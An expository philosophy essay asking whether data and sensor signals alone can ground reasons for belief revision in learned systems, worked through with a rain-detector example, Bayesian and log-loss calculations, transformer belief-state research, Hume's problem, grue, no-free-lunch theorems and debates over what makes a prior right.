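# Can non-normative evidence ground belief revision in learned systems?

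## What does it mean to ground a reason in non-normative evidence?

A learned system is a machine whose responses come largely from training on data, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include language models and robots with trained perception. New data often change what such a system predicts or asserts, and people tend to describe this as they would a person's change of mind. They might say that a robot took the corridor to be blocked because its camera showed a chair there. By "because", they may mean only that the camera image caused the change, or they may be crediting the robot with a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether facts about the robot's training data and sensor signals are enough to give it a reason, or whether there must also be a fact about what a thinker ought to believe on such data. The dispute belongs mainly to epistemology, the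 theory of knowledge and justified belief, but also draws on the philosophy of mind and learning theory.

A rain detector is a simple example of the problem. An engineer mounts a moisture sensor on a roof and records, every hour for 1,000 hours, whether it rained and whether the sensor fired.

| | Sensor fired | Sensor silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Dry | 140 | 560 | 700 |
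| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Before the detector has a reading for the current hour, it gives rain a probability of 0.30, the share of rainy hours in the log. When the sensor fires, it moves to 270/410, or about 0.659, because 270 of the 410 logged hours with a firing sensor were rainy. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for working new information into a probability, gives the same figure. The sensor fired in 90% of the rainy hours and 20% of the dry ones, so

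P(rain | sensor fires) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.659.

How did that number get into the device? In the simplest version the detector has three adjustable numbers, one for each situation it can be in: no reading yet, sensor firing, sensor silent. Training sets them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the same process in neural networks, where an algorithm adjusts the weights (the strengths of the connections) little by little so as to reduce a "loss", a measure of error. Suppose the engineer uses a common loss for probability forecasts, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what in fact happened. If p is the number for a firing sensor, its total loss over the log is

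−270 ln p − 140 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest where 270/p = 140/(1 − p), that is, at p = 270/410. Training that reaches this minimum leaves 0.659 in the detector, and from then on a firing sensor brings it up.

The facts that made 0.659 the answer are the counts in the log, the choice of loss, the fact that training reached the minimum, the wiring, and the fact that the sensor fired. None of these is a fact about what anyone ought to believe. The engineer may well have thought that her loss was the right one to use, but using it would have produced the same number even if she had been wrong.

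### Evidence, norms and grounding

Evidence here means a fact that indicates some hypothesis or raises its probability. The sensor's firing is evidence of rain. The firing raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.659, and that it does so is a further fact, an *evidential fact*. A worse sensor might fire in 20% of rainy hours and 20% of dry ones. Its firing would still be a fact, but it would not be evidence for or against rain.

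A *normative fact* is a fact about what ought to be, what is permitted or correct, or what there is normative reason to do or believe, such as the fact that someone ought to take an umbrella. Some philosophers also count evidential facts as normative, because they think that being evidence for a claim is the same as being a reason to believe it. That view needs an argument if evidence is a matter of indication or raised probability, since the counts in the log are enough to establish that the firing goes with more frequent rain.

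*Grounding* is the relation in which some facts make another fact obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) introduces it with the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The strike consists, in this case, in the picketing, while its causes lie in how the employer handled pay and benefits. Picketing alone is not enough, because people who picket a company they have never worked for are not on strike. The picketers must also drive for the company, among other things. The picketing is therefore a *partial ground* of the strike, a fact that makes it obtain only together with others. A *full ground* makes a fact obtain without any additions. In the detector's case, the fact that the log has 410 hours with a firing sensor is fully grounded in its having 270 such hours with rain, 140 without rain and no others. The 270 rainy hours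 are a partial ground. These grounds are distinct from the causes of the firings, which were raindrops and, presumably, dew.

Machine-learning researchers use "grounded" in a different sense. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024), for instance, applies it to a model that takes in images from a camera. Connecting a model to sensors in this way leaves open what, if anything, makes its camera images reasons.

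### Updates in training and updates in use

In logic, "belief revision" has a fairly narrow meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), logicians represent a belief state by a set of sentences. In the dominant theory, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, this set contains everything that follows logically from its members. An older version of the encyclopedia entry lists three kinds of change. Contraction removes a sentence, expansion adds one without removing any, and revision adds one and removes others where needed to keep the set consistent, as when a system that has stored "the roof is dry" takes in "rain is falling on the roof". The theory includes rationality postulates for these changes, and the philosopher Isaac Levi read the belief set as an agent's commitments, which go beyond what the agent actually believes.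 The theory describes an ideal, and real machines may fall well short of it. For learned systems, it is more useful to define belief revision as any change, in response to information, in what a system believes or how strongly it believes it. The detector's move from 0.30 to 0.659 could then count as belief revision, but it is far from clear that the detector believes anything.

A learned system can change in two ways. A *training update* changes its weights, or in the detector's case its three stored numbers. If the engineer logs another 90 hours with a firing sensor, only 30 of them rainy, and retrains the detector, the number for a firing sensor falls from 270/410 to 300/500, or 0.60. An *in-use update* keeps the weights fixed and changes only the system's internal state or the text it is working on. The move from 0.30 to 0.659 is an in-use update.

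*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) draws the usual contrast between two ways language models learn: in-weights learning, which adjusts the model's weights during training, and in-context learning, where the model picks something up from the text in front of it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a language model reads a story one sentence at a time, and after each sentence the researchers prompt it for its view on some concept, such as happiness. The answers shift as the story goes on, though the weights never change. The researchers call these answers the model's beliefs, which already assumes a good deal.

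In the in-use update, the only thing the detector can plausibly base its revision on is the firing of the sensor. The log was used earlier, in training, and the finished detector keeps only three numbers derived from it. Anyone who says that the 270 rainy hours are among the *detector's* reasons has to explain how something it no longer holds can be one.

### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes explanatory, motivating and normative reasons, using the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. The explanatory reason for the killing is that he believes this. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, because when he deliberates, he thinks about what she has done and not about his own state of mind. There is no normative reason,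 since she is innocent and even infidelity would not favour murder. For machines, *operative reason* is a better name than "motivating reason" because it does not suggest a motive. The idea applies to belief as well as action, and *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* treats the two together.

An explanatory reason for the detector's output of 0.659 is anything that helps explain that output. The firing and the training both qualify, as would a voltage spike that happened to push the output to 0.659 on a dry day. Researchers can deliberately do something similar to a language model. In *Stories in Space*, they also "steered" the model for happiness by directly altering its internal activity, and its answers then took a different path. The steering explains the new answers, but it is not something in the story that supports them.

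An operative reason is the consideration on which a system in fact holds or changes a belief, whether or not it is a good one. If the detector has an operative reason, it is presumably that the sensor fired. Like Othello's, this reason could be false, because a loose wire might produce the same signal and the detector would respond in the same way. Whether such a simple device can have an operative reason depends on what counts as basing, the relation between a belief and the reason on which someone holds it.

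A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief. The detector's firing seems to count in favour of believing that it is raining. So does the wet pavement in view of a camera across the street, although the detector isn't connected to that camera and the pavement plays no part in its update. Not everyone would agree about the pavement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think a fact can be a normative reason for someone only if it falls within that person's perspective, for example because they know it or are in a position to know it.

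When the detector works as it should, its firing explains the update, is the only plausible operative reason for it, and also seems to favour the belief. This makes it easy to infer that the firing justified the change because it caused it. To say that a reason is *grounded in non-normative evidence* is to claim that facts like the counts and the firing make the firing a reason. These facts might be full grounds, sufficient on their own. Or they might make the firing a reason only together with a norm of belief, such as that a belief should rest on sufficient evidence. In that case the evidence is a partial ground, and some normative fact has to supply the rest.

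### Explaining, having content, justifying

It helps to ask three separate questions about the detector:

- Can non-normative facts explain the update from 0.30 to 0.659?
- Can they give the resulting state its content as a belief, so that 0.659 is a degree of belief *that it is raining*?
- Can they justify that belief?

Two altered logs show that what explains the detector's number, what the number is about and whether it is justified are separate questions. In the first, the column headed "rain" records the hours when a neighbour's sprinkler was running, with the same counts. Training produces 0.659 by the same steps, so the explanation of the number is unchanged, but it is now doubtful that the number has anything to do with rain. In the second, the engineer made up all 1,000 rows, and the detector again ends up at 0.659. The number may still be about rain, if building and using the device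 as a rain detector is enough for that, but a forecast based on invented rows has little justification. Both changes are non-normative, so the two cases show that content and justification depend on non-normative facts, but not that such facts are enough for either.

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues for much the same separation. Bayesian updating explains how probabilities change over a set of hypotheses that already have a meaning, but not how the learner came to have hypotheses with that meaning. In an example Wu borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises her probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. Jeffrey's rule specifies how those revisions should spread to the rest of her beliefs, but it presupposes that she can already think about colours. Wu also argues that the causal history of a person's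 confidence does not establish that the confidence is rational, and that a norm can be good without explaining how anyone acquired the concepts it applies to.

Content and justification are not wholly independent, however. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about the animals. If the detector is like the snow, its 0.659 is neither justified nor unjustified. Hofweber and colleagues would call such a detector arational, meaning that norms of rationality do not apply to it, just as they do not apply to a toaster. They also hold that belief, unlike other representational states such as imagining, has truth as its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. If that is right, and if correctness is normative, then a normative fact may already be needed for the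 detector's state to be a belief, even before the question of justification arises.

The opposite mistake is to treat an explanation in terms of training as proof that nothing else is going on. Millière and Buckner call one version of it the "redescription fallacy". It argues that language models cannot reason because developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and so predicting tokens is all they do. Millière and Buckner point out that this confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. The short explanation of how 0.659 got into the detector likewise leaves open whether the detector has a belief.

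The answer matters because many arguments about AI start from the premise that AI systems have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues hold that whether a language model is subject to norms of rationality depends on whether it has belief states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue from the beliefs and desires of certain language-model agents to the conclusion that things may go well or badly for them. If only a normative fact can make an internal state a belief, both arguments depend on a normative fact that they would not otherwise need.

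### Two readings of "without normative facts"

The claim that a learned system revises its beliefs "without invoking normative facts" could be about the system or about the theory of the system.

Taken as a claim about the machine, it means that the system does not represent any normative facts, such as oughts, permissions or reasons. This is plainly true of the detector, which has one sensor and three numbers. But we can infer very little about the theory from this, because a philosopher can cite a norm that the detector does not represent. She may say, for example, that the detector's 0.659 is justified because a thinker ought to match confidence to the observed frequencies. Similarly, a beginner at chess who castles out of check breaks a rule even if he has never heard of it. Wu makes a similar point about Bayes's rule, which can be a norm for reasoners who do not consciously carry it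 out as an algorithm.

As a claim about the theory, grounding a reason in non-normative evidence means that the theorist cites no normative facts in her own account. This is possible even if the machine she describes represents many of them. Suppose that a language model reads the sensor's output and writes that one ought to believe it is raining, and that some state inside the model represents this ought. A researcher can explain the sentence by the training text, the weights and the prompt. She will mention that the model represents an ought, but that is a fact about the model, and it would hold even if nobody ought to believe it is raining. Similarly, an anthropologist can report that villagers think it wrong to fish on certain days without thinking so herself.

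Inspecting a system's internals could show that it has no representation of norms, but a theorist might still need a norm to say why its beliefs are justified. She may also be able to explain an update without citing a norm, but not justify the resulting belief without one. We therefore need to check separately whether her theory cites norms to explain updates, to specify the content of beliefs, and to justify them.

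What the detector represents matters most directly to whether it has operative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on reasons discusses an influential view that an agent acts for a reason only if it takes that reason to be normative. If the same is true of belief, the detector has no operative reason for its 0.659, because it cannot take anything to be a reason. Critics reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons even though they lack the concepts to think of them as normative. If the critics are right, the detector could have an operative reason without those concepts. Whether the firing also *justifies* its 0.659 is a separate question.

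## How far do data and sensor signals determine an update?

Training set the rain detector's output for a firing sensor to 0.659 because that number gave the lowest loss on the engineer's log. Developers train language models on the same kind of loss, which is why the models' predictions come to depend on evidence. This explanation is limited, because a log of past hours, however long, is compatible with more than one forecast for the next hour.

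### Why log loss favours the true probability

Let q be the true probability of rain given that the sensor has fired, and let p be the detector's forecast. The detector loses −ln p if it rains and −ln(1 − p) if it stays dry, so its expected loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

This is the sum of two terms, L(p) = H(q) + D(q, p), where

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

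H(q) is the *entropy* of the true distribution, a measure of how uncertain the weather still is after a firing. It doesn't contain p, so no forecast can lower it. D(q, p) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the forecast from the truth. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1,

−D(q, p) ≤ q(p/q − 1) + (1 − q)((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1) = (p − q) + (q − p) = 0.

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the true conditional probability.

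In the detector's case, q is 270/410. A forecast of 0.659 then has an average loss of 0.642 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), all of which is entropy. A forecast of 0.9 gives 0.856 nats, of which 0.214 is divergence. Staying at 0.30 after the sensor fires gives an even higher loss, 0.915 nats. Over all 1,000 hours, the average loss is 0.611 nats an hour for a detector that always forecasts 0.30 and 0.382 for one that uses its sensor. Training can reach the lower figure only by making the forecast depend on the sensor. If the sensor fired in 20% of hours whatever the weather, using it would not reduce the loss, and training would leave 0.30 in all three positions.

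In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) prove the same inequality for a network that predicts a sequence, such as text, one token at a time. For each preceding context, the expected loss is at least the entropy of the next token, and equals it only if the network's probabilities are the true ones given that context. If something earlier in the text bears on the next word, a network that ignores it has an expected loss above this minimum.

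This result depends partly on the engineer's choice of loss and on the log used for training. If the engineer had trained the detector on absolute error (the distance between the forecast and 1 for rain or 0 for dry), its best output after a firing would have been 1, with an average error of 0.341, compared with 0.450 for a forecast of 0.659. The engineer also has only a log, not the true probability. If the hours were independent of one another, a frequency based on 410 of them would typically differ from the true probability by about 0.02. Training fits the detector to the log, so how well its forecasts fit the weather depends on how the log was produced.

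### A second firing

Suppose the sensor takes another reading five minutes later and fires again. Suppose also that the two readings are independent given the weather, so that once we know whether it is raining, the first tells us nothing more about the second. A firing is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable in rain as in dry weather. This *likelihood ratio* multiplies the odds of rain each time:

3 : 7 → 27 : 14 → 243 : 28.

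The last odds correspond to a probability of 243/271, or 0.897. *Bayesian updating* for longer sequences works the same way, with the output of each step used as the prior for the next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) writes the rule in logarithms, which makes evidence additive. The log of the new probability is the log of the prior plus one term for each observation, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

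The figure 0.897, however, rests on an assumption of independence that the engineer can't check against her log, which has one reading per hour and no rows for double firings. The assumption may well be false. If dew set the sensor off the first time, the dew is probably still there five minutes later. In the extreme case, after a first firing, a second is as likely in a dry hour as in a rainy one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.659. All 1,000 rows are compatible with both 0.659 and 0.897. The engineer could start logging pairs of readings, but then she would face the same problem with a third reading.

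### Updating with fixed weights

The detector can store one number for each situation it meets. A language model cannot do that for every possible text, and yet it updates in use, with its weights fixed. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the standard account of how training on log loss can produce this. Suppose that the training data come from many tasks, each with a hidden parameter θ, and that the network sees a few examples from one task before it has to predict. The lowest average loss belongs to the prediction

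P(y | x, context) = Σ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | context),

where the sum runs over all values of θ (for a continuous parameter it is an integral). The best network therefore behaves as if it first used the context to work out which task it was facing and then averaged the predictions for the tasks that remained possible.

Suppose half of all roofs have the working sensor and half have the useless one, and it rains in 30% of hours everywhere. The engineer trains a network on records from thousands of roofs without labelling the sensors. On a new roof with no record, the best forecast after a firing is a 0.541 probability of rain. If the network is then given one past hour from that roof in which it rained and the sensor fired, the probability that the sensor works rises from 0.5 to 0.818, and the best forecast after a new firing rises to 0.623. If it rained and the sensor was silent, those probabilities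 fall to 0.111 and 0.373. The weights are the same in each case, because training has fixed a function that takes both the roof's record and the new reading as inputs and returns a forecast.

Riechers and colleagues conclude that a model that succeeds at predicting the next token will inevitably learn from context, at least for contexts like those in the training data. In one of their examples, the training text comes from two unconnected sources, one about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka. To predict well, a model has to infer from the opening words which source the text comes from.

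In this account, the prior is the mix of tasks in training. If 90% of the roofs had had working sensors, the same network would have relied more on a new sensor. *Universal priors* (2026) tests this on a statistical estimation task, using transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on mixtures of only 2, 5 or 10 distributions. Their outputs came very close to what Bayes's theorem gives with that mixture as the prior. Even so, a set of training tasks does not determine a single prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes a line of research on whether trained transformers use a memorising prior, limited to the training tasks, or a generalising one, which covers the whole population those tasks came from. If sensors vary in quality, a network with a memorising prior would treat every new roof as one of the roofs from its training.

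Agarwal and colleagues stress that their theorem identifies the best function but does not show that a given network can represent it or that training will find it, both of which have to be tested.

### Tests on small networks

Ordinary text is no good for such tests, because nobody knows the correct probabilities. Researchers instead generate sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a source that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. A simple example endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who knows the pattern but not the current position starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position. If the first symbol is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the observer gives 2/3 to the random digit's coming next. After a second 1 the position is certain, and the next symbol must be 0. The observer's probabilities for the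 hidden states are called the *belief state*. If η is the list of those probabilities, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chances of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another, the rule for updating on x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾ so that the new probabilities sum to one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from a source with three hidden states. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, 64 numbers at each position, and looked for a linear map from those numbers to the correct belief states. The mapped activity reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of cases they had left out of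 the fitting. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A source with 36 belief states gave a sharper test, because many of these states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only further ahead. A network that kept only its next-symbol prediction would not have distinguished these states. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of the states. These distances matched those between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit) and those between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the network retained more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. However, a linear map shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. "Belief state" is also a technical term, and a network may track these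 probabilities without believing anything.

Researchers have since found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward, according to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025). In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues moved from small networks to six open language models. They found that altering the activity that encoded the belief states changed the models' predictions.

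Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers' forecasts with the exact answer. In one task, the network receives a random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After 16 pairs, four equally probable outputs remain, so its forecast should have an entropy, or uncertainty, of exactly 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, far too many to memorise. On 2,000 new pairings, a transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. In another task, each sequence starts with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the network has to track that model from the symbols it produces. The average error there was 0.000075 bits. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, as when one gives an event a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8, so they also compared the full distributions and found very little difference.

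They trained other kinds of network on the same tasks. Mamba and the older LSTM carry a running state forward, while the feed-forward network receives the whole context as one long input. The average errors, in bits, were as follows.

| Network | Pairing task | Tracking task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 |

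In the table, the transformer's tracking error is 0.049 bits, over 600 times the figure of 0.000075. Agarwal and colleagues say they used a separate, parameter-matched model for the comparison, although both models have about 2.7 million parameters. The claim of near-exact updating therefore depends on the transformer's setup as well as its architecture. The large gaps between the rows are harder to attribute to tuning. An LSTM and a transformer trained on the same data with the same loss updated very differently on the same symbols, so data and loss together do not determine the update.

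Success on tasks like these is weak evidence about how a large language model treats a newspaper report. For example, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that two commercial models followed Bayesian principles for true evidence but not consistently for conflicting or irrelevant evidence.

### Hume's problem and "grue"

The calculations so far assumed that future hours will be like those in the log. In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what could justify this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present his argument as a dilemma. We cannot deduce from the log that the sensor will remain a good guide, because it could, without contradiction, fire only on dry days from tomorrow. Nor can we argue that it will remain a good guide because it has been one so far, since that argument already assumes that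 the future will be like the past. Hume thought that habit explains well enough why people expect this, but he was asking what justifies the expectation.

Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty in the 1950s. He defined an object as *grue* if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald found to be green before that date is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. Someone who is sure that past patterns will continue must therefore still specify which patterns.

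The same construction works for the detector's log. An hour is "rainish" if it is in the log and rainy, or comes after the log and is dry. Of the 410 logged hours in which the sensor fired, 270 were rainy and therefore rainish. A learner that gives "rainish" a probability of 0.659 after a firing has the same loss on the log as our detector. But when the sensor fires tomorrow, that learner will give rain a probability of only 0.341.

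One objection to "rainish" is that its definition mentions the end of the log. Goodman's reply to this kind of objection was that someone who had started with "rainish" and a matching word for the other hours would likewise have to mention the end of the log to define "rain". This symmetry does not hold for the actual detector, which has no clock and so cannot treat hours after the log differently. A network that received the date as an input could learn either rule, and the data in the log would fit both.

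Trained networks can agree on familiar data and diverge beyond it. Agarwal and colleagues trained one transformer on the tracking task with part of its attention mechanism disabled. On sequences of 20 symbols, the training length, its average error was 0.0016 bits and the intact network's was 0.000075, both tiny. On sequences of 50 symbols, the intact network's error was 0.029 bits, while the altered network's was 1.79 bits, out of the 2.32 bits that would mean complete uncertainty about five symbols.

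### No free lunch

Computer scientists have their own version of the problem. Suppose there are three sensors, each either sound (1) or faulty (0). The engineer has tested two of them and found the first sound and the second faulty. Eight combinations were possible before the tests, and two remain:

| | First sensor (tested) | Second sensor (tested) | Third sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
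| Possibility B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third sensor is sound in A and faulty in B, so a learner that guesses either answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. If we give both possibilities equal weight, the learner is wrong half the time. The same goes for any other pair of test results, so every learner has an average error of one half, including one that tosses a coin.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general theorems of this kind in the 1990s, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone predicting on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of predicting from the previous days. Each way makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on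 average. If so, choosing the method that did best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that did worst.

This conclusion depends on giving every possibility the same weight. With equal weights, the results for the first two sensors have no bearing on the third, so the average describes a world where nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who made this objection in 1995. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights need justifying just as much, and that it's unclear what a probability distribution over all possible learning situations would mean.

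A weaker result holds without the equal weights. Any rule that draws a conclusion from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an *inductive bias*, something that makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The detector's bias includes its lack of a clock, and a transformer's includes its architecture.

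### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the skeptical reading of the theorems misdescribes many standard algorithms. These algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which here means a set of candidate hypotheses or a prior over them. The user states the bias by choosing the model. Some of these algorithms provably do well relative to the chosen model.

One such algorithm picks the candidate rule that made the fewest mistakes on the data. If there are N candidates and n data points, all drawn independently from the same source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

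√(ln N / 2n).

With 1,000 data points, the excess is at most 0.059 for 1,000 candidates and at most 0.083 for a million. The opposite algorithm, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, approaches the *worst* candidate at the same rate. So in a reasonable sense, picking the rule with the fewest mistakes is the better method, whatever the source is like.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the best candidate is any good. If all 1,000 rules predict badly, the algorithm will reliably find one that predicts badly. The guarantee also assumes one unchanging source, which excludes a world in which the sensor reverses its behaviour when the log ends. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues similarly about the preference for simple hypotheses. Learning theory can justify an algorithm relative to a set of hypotheses, but it cannot show that any set is the right one for all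 situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and grant that the question of what justifies the model leads back to Hume's problem of induction.

They also concede that deep neural networks fit their account less well. An engineer who uses an explicit prior can write it down. With a deep network, researchers disagree about where the method ends and the model begins, since nobody gives the network a clearly stated set of hypotheses. The network still has a bias, but researchers may have to discover it by experiment.

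### From bias to norm

Data do not determine an update without an inductive bias, and they do not show which bias to have. Someone who thinks that reasons need norms may therefore conclude that a fact about what a learner *ought* to infer has to settle the choice of bias.

The argument fails if the question is what explains an update, because the bias that fills the gap between the data and the update comes from the architecture, starting weights and training procedure. For instance, the LSTM's large error on the tracking task comes from how it was built and trained.

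The argument is stronger as an argument about justification. Our detector and the "rainish" learner have the same log, but after the next firing the detector gives rain a probability of 0.659 and the learner gives it 0.341. Most people would say that only the detector's forecast is justified. If so, something beyond the log must account for the difference. This could be another non-normative fact, such as that sensors of this type keep responding to water, rather than a norm. To establish that it is a norm, the argument needs the further premise that no non-normative fact could make one bias the right one.

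Adding a norm may not close the gap. The rainish learner already satisfies the norm that a thinker should match confidence to observed frequencies, because 270 of the 410 firings came in rainish hours. Its beliefs are arguably also proportioned to the evidence, since relative to its prior a firing after the end of the log is evidence of dry weather. A norm that distinguished the two learners would have to be more specific, such as that one should project "rain" and not "rainish". We could then ask what makes *that* norm hold, and a natural answer would mention how rain and sensors behave. This doesn't prove that norms are unnecessary. A norm might still partly ground justification, alongside facts about the weather, but the need for a bias doesn't establish that it does.

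### What could make a prior right?

A prior is the most explicit form of inductive bias, and much of the debate is about what, if anything, makes one prior better than another. On the subjective view of probability, nothing does. A prior records a person's initial beliefs, and rationality requires only that her probabilities be consistent and that she update them by Bayes's theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the Bayesian method is optimal by such a person's own standards. If the prior reflects her beliefs, she must also expect the method to do well.

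The same data can lead to different updates under different priors, as Eliezer Yudkowsky shows in his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, on the site Read the Sequences. Someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If she first thought that every proportion of red was equally likely, and that the proportion stays fixed as she draws, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she was certain from the start that the urn held ten red and ten white balls and that nobody replaces a ball after drawing it, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red. Each red ball makes another more likely under the first prior and less likely under the second.

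Yudkowsky then imagines minds that apply the second pattern to everything, so that the more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. Such minds would do terribly in our world. They would defend their prior by saying that it has never worked before, because by their standards a long run of failures makes success more likely. Probability theory limits such minds somewhat. For instance, no prior can make each hypothesis in an infinite series of increasingly complex ones more probable than the one before, because the total would exceed 1. But probability theory still allows the behaviour in the urn. Anyone who says that nothing makes a prior right has to accept that these minds reason as well as we do.

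Yudkowsky doesn't accept it. He thinks that everything needs justification, including our trust in simple theories and past patterns, and that we can only examine that trust with the minds we have. He grants that this is circular but denies that it is empty. For example, we find that natural selection would have eliminated brains with counter-inductive priors, which helps explain how ours could work. He admits that no argument would persuade a rock. The evolutionary argument wouldn't persuade counter-inductive minds either, since they would expect whatever selection had favoured in the past to fail from now on. So it can't be a neutral proof that our priors are right. It could still describe what *makes* them right, if a prior can be right because of how it arose and how well it fits the world, regardless of who is persuaded.

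Others hold that some priors are rationally required, whatever the thinker initially believes. The oldest candidate is indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability, but the result depends on what we count as a possibility. Indifference between all proportions of red balls gives 4/11 in Yudkowsky's urn and allows learning from experience, whereas indifference between all *sequences* of red and white gives 1/2 for every draw, no matter what came before, and so rules out learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that philosophers and statisticians have largely given up on indifference as an objective starting point. A requirement that favoured the first prior over the second would have to be more specific than indifference. If it were a basic normative fact, explained by nothing else, it would be the kind of fact that an account in terms of non-normative evidence tries to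 do without.

The world's actual regularities might instead make a prior right. The detector's prior would then be good because rain continues to set off the sensor, and the rainish prior would be bad because the relationship between rain and the sensor doesn't change when a log ends. This answer appeals only to non-normative facts. It also avoids part of Hume's problem, because a prior could be right even if nobody could show this without circular reasoning.

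However, this answer makes it too easy for a prior to be right. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a prior that gives probability 1 to everything that is actually true. It fits the world perfectly, but it would lead to wildly false beliefs if things had gone even slightly differently, and nobody would call it rational to have been certain from the start that Obama would win the 2008 election. Schwarz suggests that rational priors must be *robustly* truth-conducive, meaning that they would also lead to true beliefs if circumstances were different. It is hard to say how different, and he rejects the obvious proposal that a rational prior gives high probability to whatever is true in the actual world and in all nearby possibilities. Still, such a test refers only to truth and possibility. If some version of it worked, the rational requirement would hold because of non-normative facts,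 and the line between rational requirements and facts about the world would be less clear than it first seems.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, gives a more local answer. In his "material theory of induction", particular background facts license inductive inferences case by case, and no general principle does. For our detector's forecast, these would be facts about its construction, for instance that water between two metal contacts lets a current flow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this view with an objection to Hume by Elliott Sober. Hume seems to infer from the claim that every induction relies on some assumption that all inductions rely on the same one, the uniformity of nature. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that one person is everyone's mother.

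The local answer suits the rain detector. It explains why "rain" is a better category than "rainish" without a general theory of good categories, because the contacts respond to water and not to the end of a log. It also explains why the engineer shouldn't assume that two readings five minutes apart are independent, since dew takes longer than that to dry. But someone had to learn by induction that water conducts and that dew lingers, so each background fact rests on earlier inferences with background facts of their own. Samir Okasha, another defender of the local view, finds this regress less worrying than a single assumption about the whole of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, and they also disagree with Norton about formal rules. Norton rejects all such rules, including Bayes's theorem, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep them and use local assumptions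 as inputs.

Norton's background facts are non-normative, so they could ground a reason without a norm. The detector contains no information about water or dew. That doesn't matter if a background fact can justify a forecast simply by being true. But if the forecaster has to know the fact, or at least represent it, the detector's forecast of 0.659 isn't justified even when its contacts are in perfect order.

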